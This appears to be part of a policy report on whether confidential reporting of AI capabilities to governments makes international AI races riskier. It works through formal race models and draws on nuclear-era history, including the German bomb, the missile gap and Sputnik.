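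## What race models predict when a state learns where it stands

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can speed up by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Bostrom calls true information that does harm when it spreads an "information hazard." Supporters of reporting, by contrast, expect a government that knows where it stands to take fewer risks.

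*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two rival states and makes the outcome depend partly on luck. It also finds ignorance safest. But in this version, learning about a rival can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much luck matters.

### The model

Two states compete to build a powerful but dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state's capability, x, reflects lasting advantages such as wealth and military spending, and is fixed during the race. It is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, regardless of the other state's capability.

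Each state then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its performance is x − s. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 3, the capability gap between the strongest and weakest possible states is three times what a state can gain by dropping every precaution.

A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, which is negative if it is behind:

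chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Economists call this a logistic contest function. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines when self-interest would lead states to a moratorium, uses the same kind of function. The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 69% when m is 4 and 88% when m is 10. In the limit, as m grows indefinitely, the better performer always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

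The winner puts the technology to use. It succeeds with a probability equal to its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. A state with η near 0 hardly minds who wins, while one with η at 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Each state therefore tries to maximise

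(its chance of winning × its safety) + (1 − η) × (its rival's chance of winning × its rival's safety).

A state that cuts safety is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the pair of choices where neither state could do better by changing only its own, in three scenarios. In the "unknown" scenario, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the "private" scenario, each knows only its own, and in the "public" one, each knows both.

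### Why knowledge changes the choice of safety

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a race without luck. Suppose a state is thinking of cutting its safety by 0.01.

If capabilities are unknown, the two states have the same information and choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. If one state cut its safety by 0.01, it would also win the races in which its rival was ahead by less than 0.01, which happens with probability 0.01/μ. Each of those races would be worth ηs more to it, because it would get s instead of (1 − η)s. In the half of races it would have won anyway, the cut would raise the chance of disaster by 0.01, for an expected loss of 0.01 × 1/2. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(2η). If that is more than 1, both states take full precautions.

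If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state expects to win, so it has a lot to lose from a disaster. A weak state seldom wins, so it has little to lose by lowering safety. In equilibrium, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, a state with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.26, and one with a capability of 1.4 chooses 0.74.

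These choices also narrow the gaps in performance between states. Stronger states spend more of their capability on safety, so each state's performance is only 0.47 times its capability. Cutting safety by 0.01 is then enough to overtake a rival whose capability is 0.02 higher, which makes such cuts more tempting for every state.

If capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard must lower its own safety to s minus the gap to overtake, and winning would then be worth s minus the gap to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than gap/η, so the leader chooses gap/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 or more takes full precautions, one ahead by 0.45 takes half, and two equal states take none, however capable both are.

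The laggard's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's, so in this example it never exceeds 0.1. A known wide gap makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions. The laggard still takes hardly any, but it never wins if luck plays no part in the outcome.

### The risk of disaster in two races

Comparing the scenarios requires averaging the risk over all the capabilities the two states might have. This example uses η = 0.9 and a wide range of capabilities, μ = 3.

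- **Unknown:** μ/2η is 3/1.8, or 1.67. Both states take full precautions and the risk is 0.
- **Private:** A state takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.9, so a disaster is possible only if both fall short. The chance of that is (1.9/3)², or 40%. In those races the stronger state wins, and its capability averages two-thirds of 1.9. Its safety therefore averages two-thirds, leaving a risk of one-third. The overall risk is a third of 40%, or 13%.
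- **Public:** A disaster is possible only if the gap is below 0.9, which happens in 51% of races. The gap in those races averages 0.42, so the leader's safety averages 0.42/0.9, or 0.47, leaving a risk of 53%. The overall risk is 53% of 51%, or 27%.

Public knowledge doubles the risk because two strong states may learn that they are almost level, whereas both would be careful if each knew only its own strength. As μ grows, it becomes rare for both states to be weak, but close races remain fairly common. With μ at 6, the risk is 3% if capabilities are private and 14% if they are public.

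Contests with no risk of disaster can show a related pattern. In *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, Serena (2021) found that an organiser who wants two contestants to try as hard as possible should reveal their strengths only when both are strong.

When the range is narrower, at μ = 1.44, and enmity is unchanged, unknown capabilities give a safety of 1.44/1.8, or 0.8, and a risk of 20%. If capabilities are private, the winner's capability averages two-thirds of 1.44, or 0.96. Its safety averages 0.96/1.9, or 0.51, and the risk is 49%. If capabilities are public, averaging over every possible gap gives a risk of η/μ − η²/3μ², or 0.625 − 0.130, which is also 49%.

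The last two risks differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so even without luck, public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge. With less enmity and a still narrower range, public knowledge can be clearly better. If η is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception.

### What luck changes

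When luck partly decides a race, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning only slightly. This matters most to states that know they are evenly matched, which would take no precautions without luck. With luck, each chooses a safety of 2/(mη), according to the equations in an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022). With η at 0.9, their risk of disaster falls from 100% without luck to 68% when m is 7 and 44% when m is 4, and they take full precautions once m is below about 2.2.

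Luck makes lopsided races more dangerous, because a reckless laggard can win. Suppose m is 4 and the gap is 1. In the solution to the same equations, the leader takes full precautions and the laggard chooses a safety of 0.40. The laggard wins 17% of the time, so the risk is about 10%, compared with 0 in a race without luck. Overall, the improvement in close races outweighs this added risk.

If capabilities are private, states never learn that they are evenly matched, so luck has no such concentrated effect. Weak states still cut corners on safety, and they now sometimes beat stronger, safer ones. Every state also gains less from cutting corners, so the risk falls, but more slowly than when capabilities are public.

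The table gives the risk of disaster when η is 0.9 and μ is 1.44. When the model includes luck, the private and public figures come from the draft, and the unknown figures come from the published formula.

| Decisiveness | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6. The private and public figures in this table differ by at most five points, while the unknown and private figures differ by at least 29. In this example, whether states know their own capabilities matters far more than whether they know each other's, although debate about the model has centred on the second question.

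The decisiveness of the real AI race, m, is hard to estimate. Emery and colleagues suggest that m is high if developers can reach transformative AI by training known kinds of model with more computing power, because the leading state can then expect to stay ahead. They suggest it is low if success depends on an idea nobody has had yet. The published article adds that races probably become more decisive as the technology gets closer, which would make public knowledge more dangerous late in a race than early in one.

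Officials act on how decisive they believe a lead would be, and hype can make them believe it would be more decisive. The 2023 article used language models as an example, noting that experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than that forecast implied, so it is harder to attribute officials' current expectations of rapid advances to hype. They may well conclude from this progress that a small lead will settle the race, although fast progress doesn't prove that.

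### Where reports and leaks fit

Neither model includes developers who report to governments, so applying them to reporting is an inference. A confidential report resembles a move from the unknown case to the private case, because officials learn how capable their own side is. If the report leaks, the rival learns this too, which resembles a move towards the public case.

On this reading, the models support the critics' case against reporting. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the private scenario is never safer than the unknown one, so a report can only raise the risk or leave it unchanged. Even learning that it is highly capable makes a state less careful. In the example with μ at 1.44 and no luck, a state that does not know its capability chooses a safety of 0.80, while one that learns it has the highest possible capability chooses 0.76, because its rival's performance is likely to be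 closer to its own.

This is compatible with the earlier argument that when a government plans for the worst, an accurate report about its own side never makes it more afraid of being behind. States in the model instead weigh every possibility by its probability, and they expect an informed rival to change its behaviour, which was not part of the earlier argument.

A leak could then raise or lower the risk. When μ is 1.44, a leak changes the risk by at most a few percentage points in the table, and lowers it when decisiveness is low. When μ is 3 and luck plays no part, a leak raises the risk from 13% to 27%.

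In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own. There are several reasons to be careful with theirs.

### Developers already know

In the unknown scenario, nobody in a country knows how capable it is. Real developers test their AI systems long before they brief an official, so by then they have already moved from the unknown scenario to the private one. The race model can't represent this because it treats the developer and the government as one actor.

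The effect of a report therefore depends on who decides how much safety to give up. If the developer decides, the decision-maker learns nothing new from the report, and the race model predicts no change. If officials decide, for example by setting deadlines or pressing for early military use, the report could have a large effect. In practice both have some influence. Officials also know something already from released models and benchmarks, so a report moves them only part of the way from the model's "unknown" case to its "private" case.

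### When only one side learns something

The private scenario requires both states to learn their own capabilities. Neither paper covers the case where only one state does and its rival knows it has, but this is simple to work out for a race without luck. If the uninformed state chooses safety t, the informed state does best by choosing (x + (2 − η)t)/2, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore takes fewer precautions if it learns it is weak and more if strong.

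When only one state is informed, with η at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the uninformed state chooses a safety level of 0.79. The risk is about 19%, slightly below the 20% when neither state is informed. With μ at 3, the risk rises only from 0 to about 1%. It rises much more, to 49% and 13% respectively, when both states are informed. By this calculation, American reporting would add little danger if Chinese officials knew little about their own developers' models, but much more if they were already well informed. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true.

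A leak can also be one-sided. In the public scenario, each state knows both capabilities and knows that the other state knows them too. A spy who steals a report informs only one government, and the victim may never find out. If the victim goes on behaving as it would in the private scenario, the government with the stolen report can work out the victim's performance and choose the highest level of safety that still beats it.

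With μ at 1.44, the thief wins 74% of races instead of half, but the risk of disaster falls from 49% to 45%. With μ at 3, the thief wins about 70% and the risk rises from 13% to 18%, well short of the 27% under public knowledge. In these examples, secret theft changes who wins much more than it changes the risk. If the victim discovered the theft, it would behave differently, and the risk could move closer to its level under public knowledge.

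### What the model leaves out

In this model, states race by cutting safety. Capability is fixed, and neither state can slow the other with export controls. A report that led to a crash programme would therefore not change x. Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples, such as the missile race of the 1950s, involve crash programmes, so they fit the model only loosely.

Reports can also contain information about danger. States in the model already know exactly how much each precaution reduces the risk of disaster, so nothing in a developer's report could alarm them. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they fear a disaster, and find that safety is at least as high, and usually higher, when states consider a disaster worse on average. A demonstration that persuaded officials a disaster would be worse than they had thought should therefore make them more careful.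 This supports the case for early warning, and the added care could offset some of the harm from learning about capability.

The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a state that loses the race may still run unsafe AI. In another extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. In the unknown scenario with μ at 1.44 and no luck, the risk rises from 20% to 56% when both states' precautions count equally. The extension also weakens the case for public knowledge in lopsided races, because a laggard that takes few precautions can cause a disaster even if it loses.

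Each state also chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't respond to what the other does. When competitors can respond, openness has another advantage. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that seeing a rival stop makes it easier to stop, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that hidden internal capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

Real decision-makers may not calculate like the states in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people in two-player races. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum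 of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players facing a maximum of 90% would be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development nearly doubled if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. This finding is tentative and comes from volunteers playing for small stakes. Still, these players knew how far behind they were, and knowing this doesn't seem to have made them give up.

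## Whether a confirmed lead brings restraint or a push for more

Officials who learn from a confidential report that their country is ahead can become more careful or push harder. If a state's best model is eight months ahead of its rival's, the state can spend five months on testing and still deploy first. But a lead also makes dominance more attainable. Officials who once thought it unrealistic may decide to pursue it, and then see five months of testing as time for the rival to catch up.

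Emery-Xu and colleagues' model shows the slack mechanism, in which a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more precautions. It can't show the victory mechanism because it fixes each state's capability and the value of winning.

### What a gap does in other models

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology. Both learn about the technology over time, and each can see how much the other knows. A state can deploy now, risking a disaster that would hurt both, or wait until it understands the technology better.

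If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close behind, it would rather gamble on technology it barely understands than lose. Catching up would make this laggard more careful, because it could then get the same performance at less risk. News of a narrow lead over a bitter rival is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Dan Wang estimates a gap of six to nine months between American and Chinese developers. Whether that is narrow depends on how much a laggard could still achieve by neglecting safety.

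Slack may also improve safety less than a leader expects. Stafford and his co-authors find that when states are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt states to deploy them. The extra deployment offsets some, and sometimes all, of the benefit.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states with a simpler choice, to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and C can exceed 1 because leaders may fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.

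Let p be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas give these rules:

- A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is at least 5.18(1 − p) − 1.
- It pauses even while its rival races if C is at least 19.73(1 − p) − 1.

The table applies them to two level states, and to a pair in which the leader would win 88% of the time.

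| Lowest C at which a state pauses | Level states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Suppose C is 2. Two evenly matched states could settle on both pausing or both racing, depending on whether they trust each other. If one state has a clear lead, it pauses and the laggard races. Compared with both racing, this lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. If C is 5, the laggard pauses too, and that is the only stable outcome. In this model, a lead always makes the leader more willing to pause, but it makes the laggard less willing.

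The same formulas can represent the victory mechanism if a report also changes what officials think winning is worth. Officials who believed that the two states were level and that a safe loss would be half as good as a safe win would pause alone once C reached 3.9. If a demonstration then showed them that they were ahead and convinced them that the winner would take everything, the effect would depend on the size of their lead. With an 88% chance of winning, the threshold would drop to 1.4, making them more willing to pause despite the higher stakes. With only a 62% chance, it would rise to 6.5, making them less willing.

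The paper leaves out uncertainty about who is ahead. It conjectures that states would find it easier to sustain a moratorium if they were less sure of the gap between them, which would be a reason not to tell them what the gap is.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began partly out of fear of a German one. Many scientists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. But Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and it never expanded its research into a large industrial programme.

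Secrecy made the mistake hard to correct. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), the project could tell military intelligence nothing about atomic energy, so intelligence officers knew too little to judge German progress. In late 1943 the army created Alsos, a team of scientists and soldiers who moved with the advancing Allied armies. Two Italian physicists told the team that a German bomb would take at least a decade. In Paris in 1944, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said that the Germans had made little progress.

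That November, Alsos entered Strasbourg, where Germany had placed leading physicists at the university. According to HistoryNet, the captured scientists wouldn't talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers. By the end of the month he had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remained cautious until 1945, when his staff found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt and he wrote that this seemed to rule out German use of a bomb.

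Watson (2018) claims in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* that the British government had known for well over a year that there would be no German bomb and did not tell the Americans. Even if he is right, telling them might not have stopped the project, because it carried on after Goudsmit's finding.

By then the bomb project had other purposes. The museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift from deterring Germany to building a first-strike weapon for use against Japan. The shift may have begun by May 1943, when senior planners already expected to use the bomb on Japanese forces, according to fragmentary evidence cited in IEER's *Always the Target*. The Soviet Union also became a concern. In March 1945 American bombers destroyed a German uranium plant at Oranienburg because it lay in the planned Soviet zone and American troops couldn't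 reach it before the Soviets did.

In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb, and he left at the end of 1944. He says some colleagues stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work, some to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so the project lost an argument for stopping when he left.

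Rotblat wrote this about 40 years later. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, also warns that the usual story that Rotblat left on principle is too simple. Groves's remark is therefore weak evidence of official policy, but the bombing of Oranienburg shows that denying atomic materials to the Soviets had become a real aim.

The case counts against the slack mechanism, since learning that Germany, the feared rival, had no bomb did not slow the project. It is weaker evidence for the victory mechanism, because the United States was still at war with Japan and an almost finished weapon had an obvious use there whatever Germany was doing.

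Timing may have mattered too. The project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, argues that the country might not have paid for such a rapid effort outside the war, and that scientists' fear of Germany may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. If so, accurate intelligence could have changed much more in 1942 than it did in 1944, after most of the money and effort had been spent. A report to officials today might similarly have more effect before they approve a programme than after.

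### The American monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The Americans kept making bombs during the talks and tested two at Bikini Atoll that July. *Are you really in a race?* blames the failure of early control proposals on a lack of American interest as well as on Stalin's distrust.

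Declassified American figures put the nuclear stockpile at 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The slow start may not reflect restraint, because technical problems and a shortage of material held production back. The stockpile almost quadrupled in 1948, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, which fits the victory mechanism better. But that growth also fits worsening relations with Moscow, including the Berlin blockade that began that year. The United States also added far more weapons after the Soviet test ended its monopoly.

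The hydrogen bomb is a better example of slack. Some senators and officers wanted heavy investment in it as early as 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, opposed a crash programme on technical and moral grounds, and the Wilson Center credits him with limiting its funding until the Soviet test. The monopoly gave the government time to listen to him. But he succeeded partly by arguing for fission weapons instead, so restraint on the hydrogen bomb came with building more fission bombs.

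A few people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In a memorandum of January 1946, Groves argued that a truly realistic United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. President Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war, but this doesn't show that the lead made him cautious. He had good reasons not to attack even if he had wanted to, because the stockpile was small and hard to deliver, and Soviet armies could have overrun much of western Europe in response.

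American intelligence also expected the Soviet bomb to come several years later than it did. A government that plans its precautions around a lead can run out of time if it misjudges its rival, even when it knows its own capabilities exactly.

### Games in which players pull ahead

Simulation games let researchers watch people decide what to do with a lead, though the stakes are imaginary. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. One team plays the American government, another the Chinese government, and two more play technology companies. Each turn, teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine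 whether it is safe.

The facilitator almost always offered the deploying team a chance to wait. No team in the 43 games delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew a lot about AI risk and the company teams had often spent earlier turns urging governments to take safety seriously. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Games often went better when players paused before reaching the most advanced systems.

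The teams' refusal to wait fits the victory mechanism, but the game's rules encouraged it. Reaching the most advanced AI helped a team win, and the game ended soon afterwards, so teams gained little from caution. Several teams often reached that level in the same turn, so a team that refused to wait might not have had a lead. The evidence also comes mostly from the pooled memories of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

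### How American officials use the lead

Official American texts from 2025 and 2026 mostly treat the lead as something to extend. Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which opens with Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan recommends fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter enforcement of chip controls.

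The plan also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for security risks. It recommends the research partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, so this spending on safety also serves the race. Even the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for early access would use up only a small part of a six-month lead.

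Outside government, Parrack openly bases the case for pacing on the slack a lead provides. In the official texts, this reasoning has not become the usual public justification for policy. But those texts can't reveal what officials concluded from classified briefings, and a government might talk of dominance in public while using some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

### Why restraint is hard to prove

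A leader that chooses restraint still has to convince its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it were able to. The paper identifies two problems. The power shift problem is that a promise has to hold after AI has made the leader much stronger, when breaking it may have few consequences for the leader. The type shift problem is that intentions change. Another president may take office, or the current one may grow more ambitious as domination becomes possible.

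States often show sincerity by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would avoid. Here, an aggressive leading state may be willing to sacrifice more than a peaceful one. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 20 to a leader that wants only to be left alone, and 100 to one that plans to dominate its rivals later. If each could calm its rivals by giving up 15, both would do it, and the rivals would learn nothing about which kind of leader they faced. If it took 30, only the aggressive leader would do it.

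A penalty that falls only on a leading state that breaks its word would work better. A public promise could carry such a penalty, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may be too weak by then to do so. The leading state could instead place assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked. The assets would have to be worth more to it than domination, and a sum that seems enormous today could seem trivial after rapid AI-driven growth.

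Patell and Guest also consider building AI systems that can't or won't help to attack other states. A rival would have to verify that the systems it knows about have these limits and that the leader has no other systems. The transparency-security tradeoff makes the leader reluctant to allow inspections, and ruling out hidden systems could require tracking most of the leader's computing power.

Confidential reporting probably adds to the second difficulty. A rival that knows about the reports knows that officials have seen models that it hasn't seen. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers already treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go. Regular private briefings to the government would make that view more accurate.

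A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get there first, or that the United States would abuse the advantage. Modest signals might then be enough to prevent an attack. A leaked report that confirmed a large American lead would weaken the rival's doubt that the United States will get there first, so the United States would need to send stronger signals.

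The Baruch Plan had a similar problem. The Soviet Union would have had to accept international control first and trust that the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would later give them up. Even if Truman intended to do so, Stalin could not be sure that he would still intend to when the time came, or that his successor would.

### Telling the two mechanisms apart

How officials act after their estimate of the lead changes would be more informative than their speeches about leadership, because a government can cite the same lead to justify more testing or more spending. If the slack mechanism dominates, officials should allow longer reviews and slower military adoption as the lead grows, and become less patient when it shrinks. If the victory mechanism dominates, funding and military use should grow with the lead. Officials might also raise their target. A government once satisfied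 with a six-month lead might decide it needs two years, and so never feel it has time to spare.

A report of a larger lead usually describes a more powerful model, so officials might test the model for longer because it frightens them. To separate fear from slack, researchers would have to compare how officials treat similarly dangerous models when the rival is close behind and when it is far behind. If officials tested for three months when the rival was far behind, but for two weeks when it had just released something similar, that would be good evidence of slack.

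Game designers could run a cleaner test by randomly telling some teams that they are far ahead and others that they are barely ahead. They would describe the same dangers to both groups and continue play for several turns after deployment so that a disaster has consequences. If the teams with the larger lead waited longer, that would support the slack mechanism, and if they spent more on extending the lead, that would support the victory mechanism, though some teams might do both.

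## Whether a reported lag brings subsidies, crash programmes and state control

A government that thinks it is behind in a technology can subsidise companies, start a crash programme or take control of the work. Whether a confidential report causes any of these depends on what officials already knew and had already decided to buy. The American missile build-up of the late 1950s and 1960s shows how hard it is to work out whether a report caused the response, even now that many of the secret papers are open.

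### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October a similar rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies estimated in secret how many ICBMs would follow. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a formerly classified review, gives these figures:

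| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in service |

In 1961 the Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to historians in the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The United States had about 40.

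Analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about production. The CIA had no case officers in the Soviet Union, and its U-2 spy planes photographed only part of the country. Analysts decided that finding no evidence of missile sites did not prove there were none. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote that the analysts would rather have given no numbers, but the missile was too important to leave out.

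In the mid-1950s, officials expected the Soviet Union to build 500 long-range bombers, until CIA economists showed that its factories could not be making nearly that many. Fred Kaplan, a journalist on the panel, said analysts then concluded that Moscow must have chosen to build missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500 for those.

The early figures described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, but politicians compared them with how many the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* attributes much of the scare to this mismatch. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, usually gave the highest estimates and leaked some of them to the press. Democrats, including Senators Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, used the reported missile gap against President Eisenhower. In 1960 the CIA's director,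 Allen Dulles, refused to tell senators what a new estimate contained, so Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. After Dulles answered three, the New York Times reported that he had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage.

Eisenhower could not fully rebut such claims without revealing the U-2 flights, so the evidence against the gap stayed secret while evidence for it leaked. The Soviet government had also recruited an American army officer with access to the estimates. John Prados, a historian on the panel, said this let Khrushchev plan his deceptions knowing what American intelligence believed.

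The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960, and Kaplan says senior officials changed their minds in about March 1961. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, says definitive proof came only after a satellite mission near the end of that year. Some officers remained unconvinced. Daniel Ellsberg, then a military analyst, told The Real News Network he had heard that the head of Strategic Air Command still believed in August 1961 that the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs.

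### Bad information or institutional momentum

The build-up continued after the correction. At the end of June 1961, the United States had 42 ICBMs. That September, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended having 1,000 new Minuteman missiles by mid-1967, even though he thought the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers and was not running a crash programme.

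Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, but that date is probably slightly early. A 1963 White House budget paper, *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, lists a plan for 800 Minuteman missiles by mid-1965 and 1,000 by mid-1967, so a total above 1,000 in 1965 would have to include many older missiles.

The false count of Soviet missiles can't directly explain McNamara's recommendation, because he no longer believed it. He was worried about future Soviet production. He expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964, while the highest Air Force estimate was about 850. His plan gave the United States roughly 850 by then, at least twice as many as he expected the Soviets to have.

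McNamara was also bargaining with the armed forces. According to Kaplan, the Joint Chiefs wanted 2,000 Minuteman missiles and Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000, while the White House wanted 600. When Kennedy asked why he had settled on 1,000, McNamara replied that he couldn't get the chiefs to accept fewer.

The budget also shows momentum. McNamara wanted $8.9 billion for long-range nuclear forces in fiscal year 1963, and $6.9 billion of that (78%) would pay for decisions from previous years. Officials had made many of those decisions while they believed in the gap, or while people who believed in it were pressing them to spend. Momentum can therefore prolong the effects of bad information after everyone knows it is wrong.

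In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". He also said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. By late 1961 he still did not know what the Soviet Union would build next, and he could not have learned this from a better count of its existing missiles.

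The correction still had some effect. McNamara rejected Air Force and Navy plans that would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. He was confident that American intelligence would notice a larger Soviet build-up in time, so he could expand Minuteman production capacity as a hedge instead of ordering all the missiles at once. The false estimates probably helped speed up the start of the American build-up, but pressure from the services and fear of future Soviet production did more to determine its final size.

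The correction also exposed a real Soviet lag. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was ahead. Tim Naftali, another historian on the panel, argues that Khrushchev could no longer bluff, so he tried to deter the Americans by pressuring them around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right, a state that cannot catch up quickly may respond to an exposed lag by taking risks elsewhere.

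### Sputnik

Eisenhower knew well before the public that a Soviet satellite was likely. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley quote his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, who remembered him saying he had worried about a launch for three years or more. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues found that Eisenhower gave low priority to speed in the American satellite programme until Sputnik went up.

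The public launch of Sputnik had much larger effects than the private warnings. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird credit Sputnik and the Soviet missile test with new science programmes, financial aid for students and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Congress created NASA in 1958. Officials had expected most of what they learned about satellites, but Congress and voters were now willing to pay for a response.

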